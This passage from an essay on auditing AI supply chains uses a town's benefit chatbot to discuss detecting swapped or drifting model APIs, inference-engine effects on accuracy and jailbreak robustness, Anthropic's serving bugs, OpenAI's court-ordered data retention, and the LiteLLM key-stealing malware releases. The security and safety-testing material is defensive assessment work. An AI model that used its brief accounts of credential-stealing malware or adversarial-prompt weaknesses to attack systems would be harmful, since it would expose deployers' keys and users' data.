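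A town that buys through normal procurement is unlikely to deal with a shadow API itself, but a small contractor building the chatbot for a fixed price might use one. The town would then see only the model's name on the contractor's invoice.

### The same open-weight model at different hosts

Differences between reputable hosts are smaller but common. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 endpoints that all served gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They differed by 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and by 9.5 points, or about three of 30 questions, on the mathematics competition AIME 2025. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports gaps of tens of points between hosts on harder tasks, and finds that the more expensive hosts were faster but not more accurate. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) adds that hosts offer different context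 windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If a host's window were too short for the retrieved passages, the model might not receive the end of the town's benefit rules.

Such differences can arise without bad faith. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) isolated one cause, the inference engine, which is the software that runs a model. They ran five models on five popular engines and on a reference program, with the same weights, hardware and settings. The engines round numbers differently and have different defaults. If this changes one token early in an answer, the rest of the answer can change too.

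For one model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the engine alone. The results of a safety test that the developer ran on one engine may therefore not hold on the host's engine. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even within a single engine, swapping only the routine that computes attention, a central step in the model's arithmetic, changed the text for 39 to 55% of prompts.

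These results make substitution harder to prove. If honest hosts differ this much, a significant test result may mean that the supplier swapped the model or only updated its software. Either change matters to the tenant only if it alters the answer about her claim.

### Changes from one day to the next

Even thorough tests before the launch cannot detect changes that the supplier makes to the town's service afterwards. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that repeating the MMD test every hour would cost about $146 a year for one endpoint, compared with 14 cents for the paper's own method. That method sends the letter "x", asks for one token in return, and checks whether the average log probabilities have shifted. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of additional training.

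Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, but roughly four-fifths of the endpoints served such models, so this is only weak evidence that they are less stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside the providers knows what most of the changes were. At least one was probably trivial, since the probabilities stayed the same and only the way the service split text into tokens had changed.

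Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method that needs only text. It starts by finding prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely output. At temperature zero, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears.

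This method detected eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who never read the changelog would have kept using the old name without knowing that requests were going to another model.

Newer services also let a model choose between tools, for example to search a database or send a form. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD test to these choices instead of to text. This would matter to the town if its chatbot began opening claims by itself.

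### Anthropic's serving faults

The best-documented case of a service getting worse without a change of model comes from Anthropic, a supplier. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, it explained that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers in August and early September. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to tell apart from the usual mix of feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. According to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), it had found the causes and put fixes in place by 12 September.

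Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Nothing in the published record contradicts this, but the motive made little difference to the people who got bad answers. One cause of those answers was routing that sent requests to wrongly configured servers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note that the problems affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

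That figure shows how hard such a fault is to catch from outside. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, a test that compared text could not detect a substitute model that wrote 20% of the answers. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's bugs may have distorted answers more than quantisation does. But a town that sent a handful of test questions in August could easily have received only good answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) mentions that Claude runs on three different hardware platforms, so a test that reaches only one of them gives little information about the other two.

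An assessment that covered only the model's weights would have missed the problem altogether, however carefully the assessor had done it.

### Parts that pass on their own and fail together

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue more generally that assessors usually test either the model or the finished application, and that both approaches can miss effects that arise between the components. They call it a cascade when one component's output changes what the next one does.

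In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the model writes a crisis response. The passing complaint becomes a formal report at work, although each component has done roughly what its maker intended.

The example is invented, and the paper contains no experiments. Neumann and Singh cite earlier work on accuracy losses in chains of small models, but they argue mostly from how such systems fit together. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, similarly argue that AI components depend on each other in undeclared ways. For instance, a search index works properly only with the program that turned its documents into numbers. They do not test how often such dependencies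 cause harm either.

The measurements by Pape and colleagues provide better support, although they did not set out to test this claim. They compared Ollama, a popular engine, with the reference program on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct on reference program | Correct on Ollama | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 90.8% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7% | 91.8% | +0.1 |
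| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.4% | 94.0% | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 74.3% | −9.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5% | 61.9% | −16.6 |

An assessor who tested Ollama with the Qwen3 models would have found nothing wrong with the engine, and one who tested the DeepSeek model on the reference program would have recorded a score of 78.5%. Neither could have predicted that the DeepSeek model would score 61.9% on Ollama. This is a real combined effect under controlled conditions, though it involves only two components and fairly small models.

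The other cases are weaker evidence. Anthropic's bugs and the resellers' version of Gemini show that a sound model can give bad answers because of the system around it. But in those cases a component was faulty or somebody had probably changed its settings, so a good test of that component might have found the problem. The claim remains largely untested for the combination that matters most to the town, in which a filter, a retrieval index, standing instructions and a model come from different organisations. Under the filter company's rules, a tenant's remark about despair over her rent could plausibly count as an emergency and cause the filter to block the answer about her claim. None of these studies measured how often something like that happens.

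### Testing the finished chatbot

A practical reply to Neumann and Singh is to test the whole service. The town could write several hundred realistic questions, have experienced caseworkers write down the correct answers, and submit the questions through the public page. If the chatbot gives the wrong starting date, the test shows it, whether the fault lies in the model, the engine, the filter or an outdated leaflet. The town doesn't need a reference copy, log probabilities or cooperation from any supplier.

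The MMD test responds to harmless changes of wording and may miss a serious mistake if it is rare. A caseworker who reads the answers can ignore the changes of wording and recognise the mistake.

Neumann and Singh accept that application tests register outcomes, but object that these tests often do not reveal the cause and may miss behaviour the tester did not think of. Both points are fair, but the first is less serious than it sounds, because a town that finds wrong dates can withdraw the chatbot or send every question about dates to a human while someone looks for the cause. The town can also do part of the search itself by changing one component at a time, as Pape and colleagues did with engines. For example, it could switch off the filter in a test copy or put the correct passage directly into the prompt. It would need the supplier's help to do this with parts inside the supplier's service.

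The second point is harder to answer because detecting rare failures takes many test questions. If 300 test conversations contain no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 10,000 conversations a year, that rate would mean about a hundred tenants getting a seriously wrong answer. The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble what tenants ask and that the service stays the same.

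The cheap change detectors can help check that last assumption. The town could run one every day and repeat the full test when it raises an alarm, much as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest. The town should also repeat the full test occasionally without an alarm, since neither detector would detect a new filter that reacts only to certain questions. To assess the quality of answers, I would put end-to-end testing first and use component tests mainly to find the causes of problems.

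### What the answers cannot show

Passing a test is weak evidence even about the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that a close enough imitation could pass both of their tests, and that a result from one week does not apply to the next. When a service fails a test, the result does not show whether the supplier changed the model, the software or the hardware.

The larger gap is that comparing answers, however many the auditor collects, cannot show what happens to the tenant's data. Answers, like captured traffic, look the same whether the model supplier deletes her message or keeps it. They also look the same if an employee of the supplier reads the message, a sub-processor in another country stores a copy, or the supplier adds it to a collection for training later models, because these differences arise outside the calculation that produces the answer.

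Reuse for training is a partial exception. The town could plant an invented phrase in its test messages and later check whether a newer model can complete it. Success would be strong evidence that someone had trained the model on the messages, but failure would show very little, since models do not memorise everything in their training data.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that let an outsider verify which software and model are running there. With the right settings, they can also hide users' messages from the company that operates the machine. In a trial with a small Llama model, the sealed area reduced total output by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once, and by about 15% with a single request. The town would then have to trust the chip maker instead of the supplier's word. The supplier would also have to offer such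 an environment, which would protect messages only inside the sealed area, not in the filter company's logs or the transcripts on the town's rented server.

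## What outages, breaches and court orders at suppliers changed

In an impact assessment, most statements about suppliers come from contracts and product pages. A correct statement can later become false because of an event at the supplier or at a company the supplier depends on. The four statements below are invented, but the town could reasonably have made them about its housing-benefit chatbot. The events that would have undermined them are real and took place between May 2025 and October 2026.

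### "The model supplier deletes messages after 30 days"

Suppose the chatbot had been running on OpenAI's standard model API in the spring of 2025. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer Lightcap (2025) told customers that the company removes API messages and answers from its logs after 30 days. The town could have copied this period into its assessment.

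The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In January 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep all of it, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang ordered it to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

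In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would force it to disregard its commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses, educational institutions and governments. Wang kept the order in place, and on 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also refused to lift it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

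For about four and a half months, then, the 30-day period did not apply to the following customers:

| Service | Did OpenAI have to keep the data? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| Standard API | Yes |
| API with a zero-data-retention agreement | No, because OpenAI never stored the messages |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |

Being in Europe did not exempt the town's data from the preservation duty. The agreement that ended the duty let OpenAI stop preserving data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which implies that it had been preserving them until then. OpenAI must still keep data from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the users are, an exception that its notice to customers omits.

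The harm to the tenant would probably have been small. Lightcap wrote that OpenAI stored the data separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. The tenant's account of her illness would have been kept for months longer than the town had told her, but nothing in the record suggests that an outsider would have read it.

The court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which did not include API customers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). Stein upheld the decision in January 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* states that the company handed over the sample after removing or masking personal details, and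 that the Times had first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

The publishers have since asked for sanctions against OpenAI, partly for deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The opposing party in a lawsuit can see deletion as destruction of evidence, even when a data-protection officer would welcome it.

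An assessor who had drawn a wider boundary could have written that a court might suspend deletion, but could not have known that it would, especially as Wang had at first refused. The lawsuit had been public since December 2023, and the argument about deletion had been before the court since January 2025. OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise, as Lightcap words it, also has an exception for data the company is legally required to keep.

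If the town had known about the risk, it could have asked OpenAI for a zero-data-retention agreement, which would have kept the tenant's messages out of the order if OpenAI had agreed. The FIfF analysts had objected that a promise to delete does not protect anyone from the organisation making it. The OpenAI case shows that even an organisation willing to keep such a promise may not be allowed to.

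### "Only the model supplier has our staff's account details"

Somebody in the town's IT department needs an account on the website where OpenAI's API customers manage their access keys and settings. The town might have listed OpenAI as the only recipient of that person's details.

OpenAI used an outside company, Mixpanel, to analyse how people used its website. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that on 9 November 2025 Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had entered its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November and OpenAI published its notice the next day, so customers learned of the breach 17 days after Mixpanel did.

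The dataset may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser types, referring websites and account numbers. It did not include chats, API requests, passwords or access keys. OpenAI did not say how many people the breach affected. In December the company clarified that it had also affected some ChatGPT users who had written to the help centre or logged in to the API website.

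The tenant does not appear in such a dataset but could still be affected indirectly, which is a reason to consider including Mixpanel in an assessment of risks to tenants. OpenAI warned that attackers could use the details for phishing, and a convincing email to the named person who looks after the town's account might give attackers the password. What they could then see would depend on what the account gives access to. In its notice, OpenAI does not report that this happened to anyone.

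A tester could probably have found this dependency easily by recording her browser's traffic while logged in, because Mixpanel measured activity on a web page. Researchers saw trackers on chatbot pages in much the same way. But she would have had to test the supplier's administrator website as well as the page that tenants use.

Finding Mixpanel could have prompted a simple precaution, such as registering the account under a shared office address instead of an employee's name, though it would not have let her predict the breach. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel afterwards, so even an assessment that had correctly listed the company would have needed correcting.

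### "The gateway runs on our own server"

Many organisations reach language models through a gateway, a program that connects an application to several model suppliers and tracks costs. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. If the town installed LiteLLM on its rented server, an inventory arranged by who runs each part would list it under the town's IT department, next to the web page. LiteLLM would also hold the town's access keys for every model supplier.

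In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM that stole such keys, two versions in March and one in October. All three appeared on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attackers got in | Stolen credentials, apparently taken through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used | A key that LiteLLM had exposed in May and never revoked |
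| How they published the malware | By uploading it directly to PyPI | Through LiteLLM's own release system, which signed it |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Safe | Infected |

The March figures are from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a much shorter time, about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure fits the number of downloads better. The *Incident Report* estimates that LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute. At that rate, there would be 68,000 in 40 minutes, well short of 119,000. LiteLLM still advised everyone who had installed or upgraded it during a period of more than five hours to check their systems.

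The March versions searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. They could also reach organisations that had never chosen LiteLLM, because some other AI tools install it automatically.

The October attack began with a mistake in May, when LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories. The times in the table come from *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (KIberblick, 2026), which also reports that the malware ran whenever a Python program started on an infected machine and took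 the model suppliers' keys from the gateway's database. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

A town that installed any of these versions would still have run the gateway on its own server, but outsiders could have got at the keys because they wrote the program and could change it. The assessor needs to record who can change each part as well as who runs it. The exposure-notification framework had the same problem, since it ran on Ben's phone but Google could replace it overnight. The town is better off than Ben because it can decide when to install a new version.

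An assessor who asked how new code gets onto the server would have found a weakness she could fix, although no realistic boundary would have led the town to an old key at LiteLLM or to the company's choice of security scanner. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations simply fetched the newest version. It recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing anything new, and using a lock file, which fixes the exact version and a checksum for each package. A three-day wait would have stopped all three malicious versions, which disappeared from PyPI within three hours.

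The protections that had worked in March were less reliable in October. In March LiteLLM could reassure customers who used its official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, because the image contained fixed versions. In October the labels many users rely on to get a current image, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to infected images. After the March attack LiteLLM had also started signing its images so that customers could verify where they came from, but a signature could not help much once an attacker controlled the system that made the releases.

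Delaying updates also carries risk. In March LiteLLM recommended version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had a new safe release. It later disclosed on its security pages that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in how the gateway checked access keys. A town that followed the March advice and then stopped updating could have avoided the malware but kept the flaw. LiteLLM has since decided to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them, so users of the public version will get those fixes later. A waiting period therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes, and someone at the town has to decide which ones are urgent.

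Even a correct list of suppliers may not be detailed enough. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the software package that the French AI company Mistral provides for using its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service without that package. If two towns had rented the same model from Mistral but only one used the package, that town might have been exposed while the other was not.

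LiteLLM also had a fault in March 2026 that involved no attacker. If a customer's safety filter returned all of a request's data, the gateway could write the request's access keys to its logs in readable form. Anyone with access to the logs, including staff at any outside monitoring company the customer used, could then have read the keys. The filter and the gateway might each have passed when tested separately. LiteLLM rated the fault as severe and listed its duration as unknown. The town could check for this kind of fault by sending a request containing a fake key through the finished chatbot and searching all the chatbot's logs for that key.

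### "If one supplier fails, we switch to another"

The gateway makes it easy to change models, so the town might have promised to use a second supplier whenever the first was unavailable. This backup works only if the two suppliers do not depend on the same company.

On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, disrupted ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and many other services for several hours. Cloudflare traced the fault to a file used by its bot-detection system, which had grown too large for its software to handle. The chatbots could become unreachable without a mistake by either AI company. A town that planned for its caseworkers to use one chatbot's website if the other failed could have found both unavailable.

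An assessor could have discovered in advance that both websites used Cloudflare, because the route of web traffic is partly visible from outside. Discovering which other companies the suppliers' internal systems had in common would have been harder. For the town's tenants, it matters more whether they can get help without an AI supplier. If a tenant has to apply before the end of the month to avoid losing a month's benefit, a page that shows the office's phone number during an outage may protect her better than a second model would.

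A supplier's repairs may also cause an interruption. In 2026 an attack on TanStack, a set of open-source components for web applications, affected the keys that OpenAI uses to sign its own apps. A signature lets a computer check that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* reported no sign that anyone had signed malware with the keys, but the company replaced its certificates, and Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June 2026 to keep them working. If caseworkers used such an app, the town's IT department needed to know that before the deadline. An assessment limited to the public chatbot would not have listed the app, though an ordinary inventory of office software should have.

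### How often suppliers fail in these ways

A single well-documented case proves that a path to harm exists. After October 2026, nobody can reasonably claim that a signed LiteLLM release must be safe. But these cases are poor evidence of how often such problems occur, because they come from companies that noticed a problem and published it, and a breach at a famous company gets a lot of attention even when the harm is slight.

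The available counts are also difficult to interpret. PyPI counted downloads, and one company's automated build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, puts the March attack's reach at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure is hard to reconcile with 119,000 downloads. It may include pipelines that installed internal copies, or that used LiteLLM without receiving the malicious version. None of these counts measures how many people had their data stolen.

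Two successful attacks in seven months is a bad record for one product, but that rate doesn't apply to all software, because a gateway that stores the keys to many paid AI services is an unusually attractive target.

The number of packages does suggest that rare events can add up. Cesarano and Monperrus examined a collection of 48 open-source projects that people use to build and run AI systems, and found that together they depended on 11,508 packages. Suppose each package had a chance of one in 100,000 of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would be compromised is then

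1 − (1 − 0.00001)^11,508 ≈ 11%

If the chance is one in a million per package, the result is only about 1%. The true rate is unknown, so the town cannot tell from the calculation which figure to believe. The town's chatbot would also need far fewer packages than the whole collection.

The town can more reliably estimate its own exposure to an attack like the one in March. If it installed the newest version of LiteLLM once that month, at a random time of day or night, it had about a 1 in 290 chance of doing so while the malware was on PyPI. If it updated only during German office hours, when the attack took place, the chance was about 1 in 70. A system that automatically fetched the newest version every hour would certainly have installed the malware. If the town waited three days before installing each new version, the chance would have been zero, however often attackers tried this.

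## How much of the supply chain a deployer can see

To include a company in its risk assessment before a breach, the town has to know that the company is involved in its chatbot, which is easier to see afterwards. To find its suppliers' suppliers, the town can search public documents, read what its suppliers publish about themselves, or ask them.

### A map made from public documents

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) maps who supplies, funds and owns whom in AI. It starts from 36 organisations that provide AI models, such as OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. For every month since November 2022, a program searched Google for each organisation's name together with words like "partnership", "investment" or "licensing", ran extra searches on three news sites, and downloaded the pages it could open. A language model then read each page twice and listed every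 relationship between two organisations, with its type, direction and supporting passage.

This produced over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. For most of their analysis, Cen and colleagues dropped names that appeared fewer than three times, leaving 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links.

They checked 50 random entries by hand against the sources. Forty-five were correct, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four, for instance because the page no longer existed. That is a good result, but the check did not cover the direction of links and could not reveal relationships that the program had missed.

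The map could help the town with its plan to switch suppliers during an outage. If the town wanted to use OpenAI and Anthropic as backups for each other, it could look up which companies have links to both, and would find Google among them. These links do not show that a tenant's message would pass through Google's machines in either case, but the town could ask each supplier whether it would.

The most serious gap is private contracts. Companies often announce deals with famous partners, but few would announce a contract for a town's safety filter or the server it runs on. The searches were also in English and simulated a user in San Francisco, and the program could not read pages behind a paywall. Some sources contradict each other. In February 2026, one report put NVIDIA's planned investment in OpenAI at up to $100 billion and another at roughly $20 billion. The town can therefore use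 the map to find a dependency but not to rule one out.

### Concentration and chokepoints

Cen and colleagues also measured how unevenly the links are distributed. They used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, which is the sum of the squares of each company's share of all recorded links. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same index. For four companies with 25% each, this number is 4. If one company has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is about 1.9.

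| Links between companies | Companies | Share of links held by the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Chips and computing power | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

Some of this concentration comes from the method. Every search began with one of the 36 organisations, so those were bound to collect more links than a small filter company. Cen and colleagues see a sign of good coverage in the figure for models, 28, because it is below 36. I don't find this convincing, because a search that found only the best-known companies would also produce a low figure. On the other hand, they counted links, not money, and they expect shares based on revenue to look even more concentrated.

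They also conclude that concentration has been rising. The top tenth's share did rise, but so did the equivalent number of equal companies. Taken alone, the second increase would mean that the links had become more evenly spread.

To find chokepoints, Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to group organisations that share many partners, then counted each organisation's partners outside its own group. Google had 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and NVIDIA 443. For chips and computing power, NVIDIA had 165 and AMD, the next highest, had 48. The researchers infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies.

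The warning is sensible, but a count of partners does not show how hard a company would be to replace. It can also miss small, widely used components. Anyone can install the LiteLLM gateway without signing a contract or announcing a deal, so a search for partnerships and investments would rarely find its users.

### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term *accountability horizon* for the point in a supply chain beyond which an organisation cannot see. An organisation generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but not those further along the chain.

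According to the map by Cen and colleagues, IBM rents larger models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need them. Suppose the town had bought its chatbot from IBM under this arrangement. The town would know about IBM from the contract and could learn about OpenAI by asking. It would probably not know which cloud company's machines had processed a particular tenant's message, or who at that company could read the logs.

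OpenAI would also have a limited view, since it would receive a question about housing benefit without knowing that a wrong date could cost the tenant a month's rent. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a risk assessment requires knowing both how a system was made and how people use it, and that often nobody knows enough about both.

Even a direct supplier's service can be hard to see into. Neumann and Singh point out that a content-moderation service looks like a single component to its customers but may contain a model, additional filters and a review queue. If people staff that queue, they may read what tenants write about their illnesses, although the town's inventory lists only software. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a similar problem with standing instructions. Each organisation in the chain can add its own and sees only those, but the model's answer depends on all of them.

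The town could avoid some of this by running an open-weight model itself. But Neumann and Singh note that the software around an open model can still be closed.

The part of the supply chain that a deployer cannot see also changes. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that OpenAI used Microsoft's cloud exclusively. By 2026, the map showed OpenAI's models on Google Cloud as well, so a town that had copied the 2023 description into its assessment would now have an incomplete list.

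A limited view of the supply chain makes it harder to explain decisions as well as to assess risks. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a company that must explain its system's predictions but cannot examine its suppliers' models. The company has to base its explanation on the suppliers' explanations, and it becomes less reliable as the chain gets longer. If a tenant asked why the chatbot had told her she could not claim, a caseworker could check which leaflets the program had retrieved but would have to rely on the supplier for the rest of the explanation.

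Cobbe and colleagues base their argument on how companies build and sell these services. They did not measure how far along the supply chain organisations can see, which probably depends a good deal on how hard they look. For example, OpenAI's customers could probably have found Mixpanel, two steps away, by recording their own browser traffic.

### Engineers who thought it was someone else's job

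The people who build the components may not be able to tell the town what it needs to know. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI, mostly engineers, about the harm their systems might do. They came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects on four continents. Most accepted that harm was possible, but many thought preventing it was a job for somebody earlier or later in the chain.

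A researcher who had developed a general method for improving models saw nothing in it to worry about beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. An engineer who built translation demos from existing components assumed the next engineer would know about bias, and said the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was much closer to the users, but was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers for him.

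Widder and Nafus trace this attitude largely to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that each team can ignore how the others work. Modularity is a good way to write software, but the engineers had extended it to responsibility. Practical limits also contributed. One participant had no working time for such questions, and others said a company with thousands of customers could not get to know each one.

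But AI systems do not divide so neatly. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy of conventional ones. The inference engine tests described earlier support this on a small scale, since one model lost almost 17 points on an engine that hardly affected other models. If the developers of the engine and the model are each responsible only for their own part, nobody is responsible for a loss that comes from combining the two.

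The interviews also suggest that a supplier's written answers may be less informed than they look, so the town could ask a careful question and get a reply from someone who had to guess. One engineer struggled with an internal privacy questionnaire because his team did not know how the data storage was secured. Another team had asked a contractor to write its model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits.

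The interviews covered only 27 people, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so they can't show how common these attitudes are. They also took place before the release of ChatGPT, and large suppliers may since have hired people to answer customers' questions.

Some developers did not leave the problem to others. One team had removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face-detection tool into one that recognises people. Several participants said that concern for their company's reputation, or their own, made them think about how customers used their work. Widder and Nafus therefore suggest that customers routinely ask suppliers for model cards, and ask whether people consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it were paid fairly. Buyers of physical goods already ask such questions. Widder and Nafus did not test whether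 this would work for AI, but it would at least give someone at the supplier a reason to find out the answers.

### What model suppliers publish

The town can learn some things without asking. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers out of 100 for how much they disclosed about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A middle group of seven, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, averaged 36.

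The average in 2024 had been 58, but the 2025 index was the first to revise the original criteria (Stanford University, 2025), and Wan and colleagues also added companies they had not scored before. The 17-point fall is therefore a poor measure of how much less companies now disclose. Individual cases are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but it no longer did so in 2025.

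A few items matter more to the town than the total score. Anthropic disclosed enough on all but two of the points where OpenAI did. One of the two was the policy on keeping and deleting data, which the town would want to know about early. Even a clear policy can be overridden, as OpenAI's customers discovered when a court suspended the company's 30-day deletion period.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use the models and the effects of that use. The town hardly needs to know about computing power, but it would be very useful to know how often people elsewhere had acted on wrong answers about benefits. Most developers publish test results, though often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how much the test questions overlap with the training data. The town would still have to write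 its own questions and test the finished chatbot with them.

Open weights did not guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all let people download their models, averaged only 30.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. The index includes only four such companies, so other explanations are possible. It counts only public information, and a large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. A high score means that a company disclosed a lot, not necessarily that it treats data well.

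There is much less evidence about how deployers check their suppliers. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports on an industry meeting on software supply chains in September 2025, where participants said that organisations found it hard to choose outside models they could trust, and worried about how long suppliers kept their data. The participants already work on supply-chain security, so other organisations may well check less. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build such models into software, asking how users decide whether to trust a model and how far they can trace its origins. These users can at least inspect the files they download, which a town that rents a model through an API cannot do.

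### Who can get an answer

A deployer may know which question to ask, but the supplier can often ignore it. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a large AI company depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may be unable to run its service without the company. The company can therefore offer a standard contract on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and reserve the right to change or withdraw its own service.

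The Robert Koch-Institut was in a similar position with Apple and Google in 2020, despite having a national government behind it. It had to rely on the companies' own descriptions of their framework, with little time and no workable alternative on iPhones. The town matters far less to its model supplier than Germany did to Apple, but it can choose another model or postpone the launch. SURF, the purchasing cooperative that advised Dutch universities against using Copilot, got further explanations and changes from Microsoft. These few cases suggest that a customer's ability to refuse a product matters at least as much as the customer's size.

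An organisation at the end of the supply chain can still have power over its suppliers. Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by who supplies whom, with the chip manufacturer TSMC at the top and US federal agencies and the US military near the bottom. Yet the US government can regulate its suppliers or take a very large contract elsewhere. A country that buys little and hosts none of the infrastructure has much less bargaining power.

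Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, write that governments in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia have less power to make providers take fairness and transparency seriously. In ten years, they found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across all these regions. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms.

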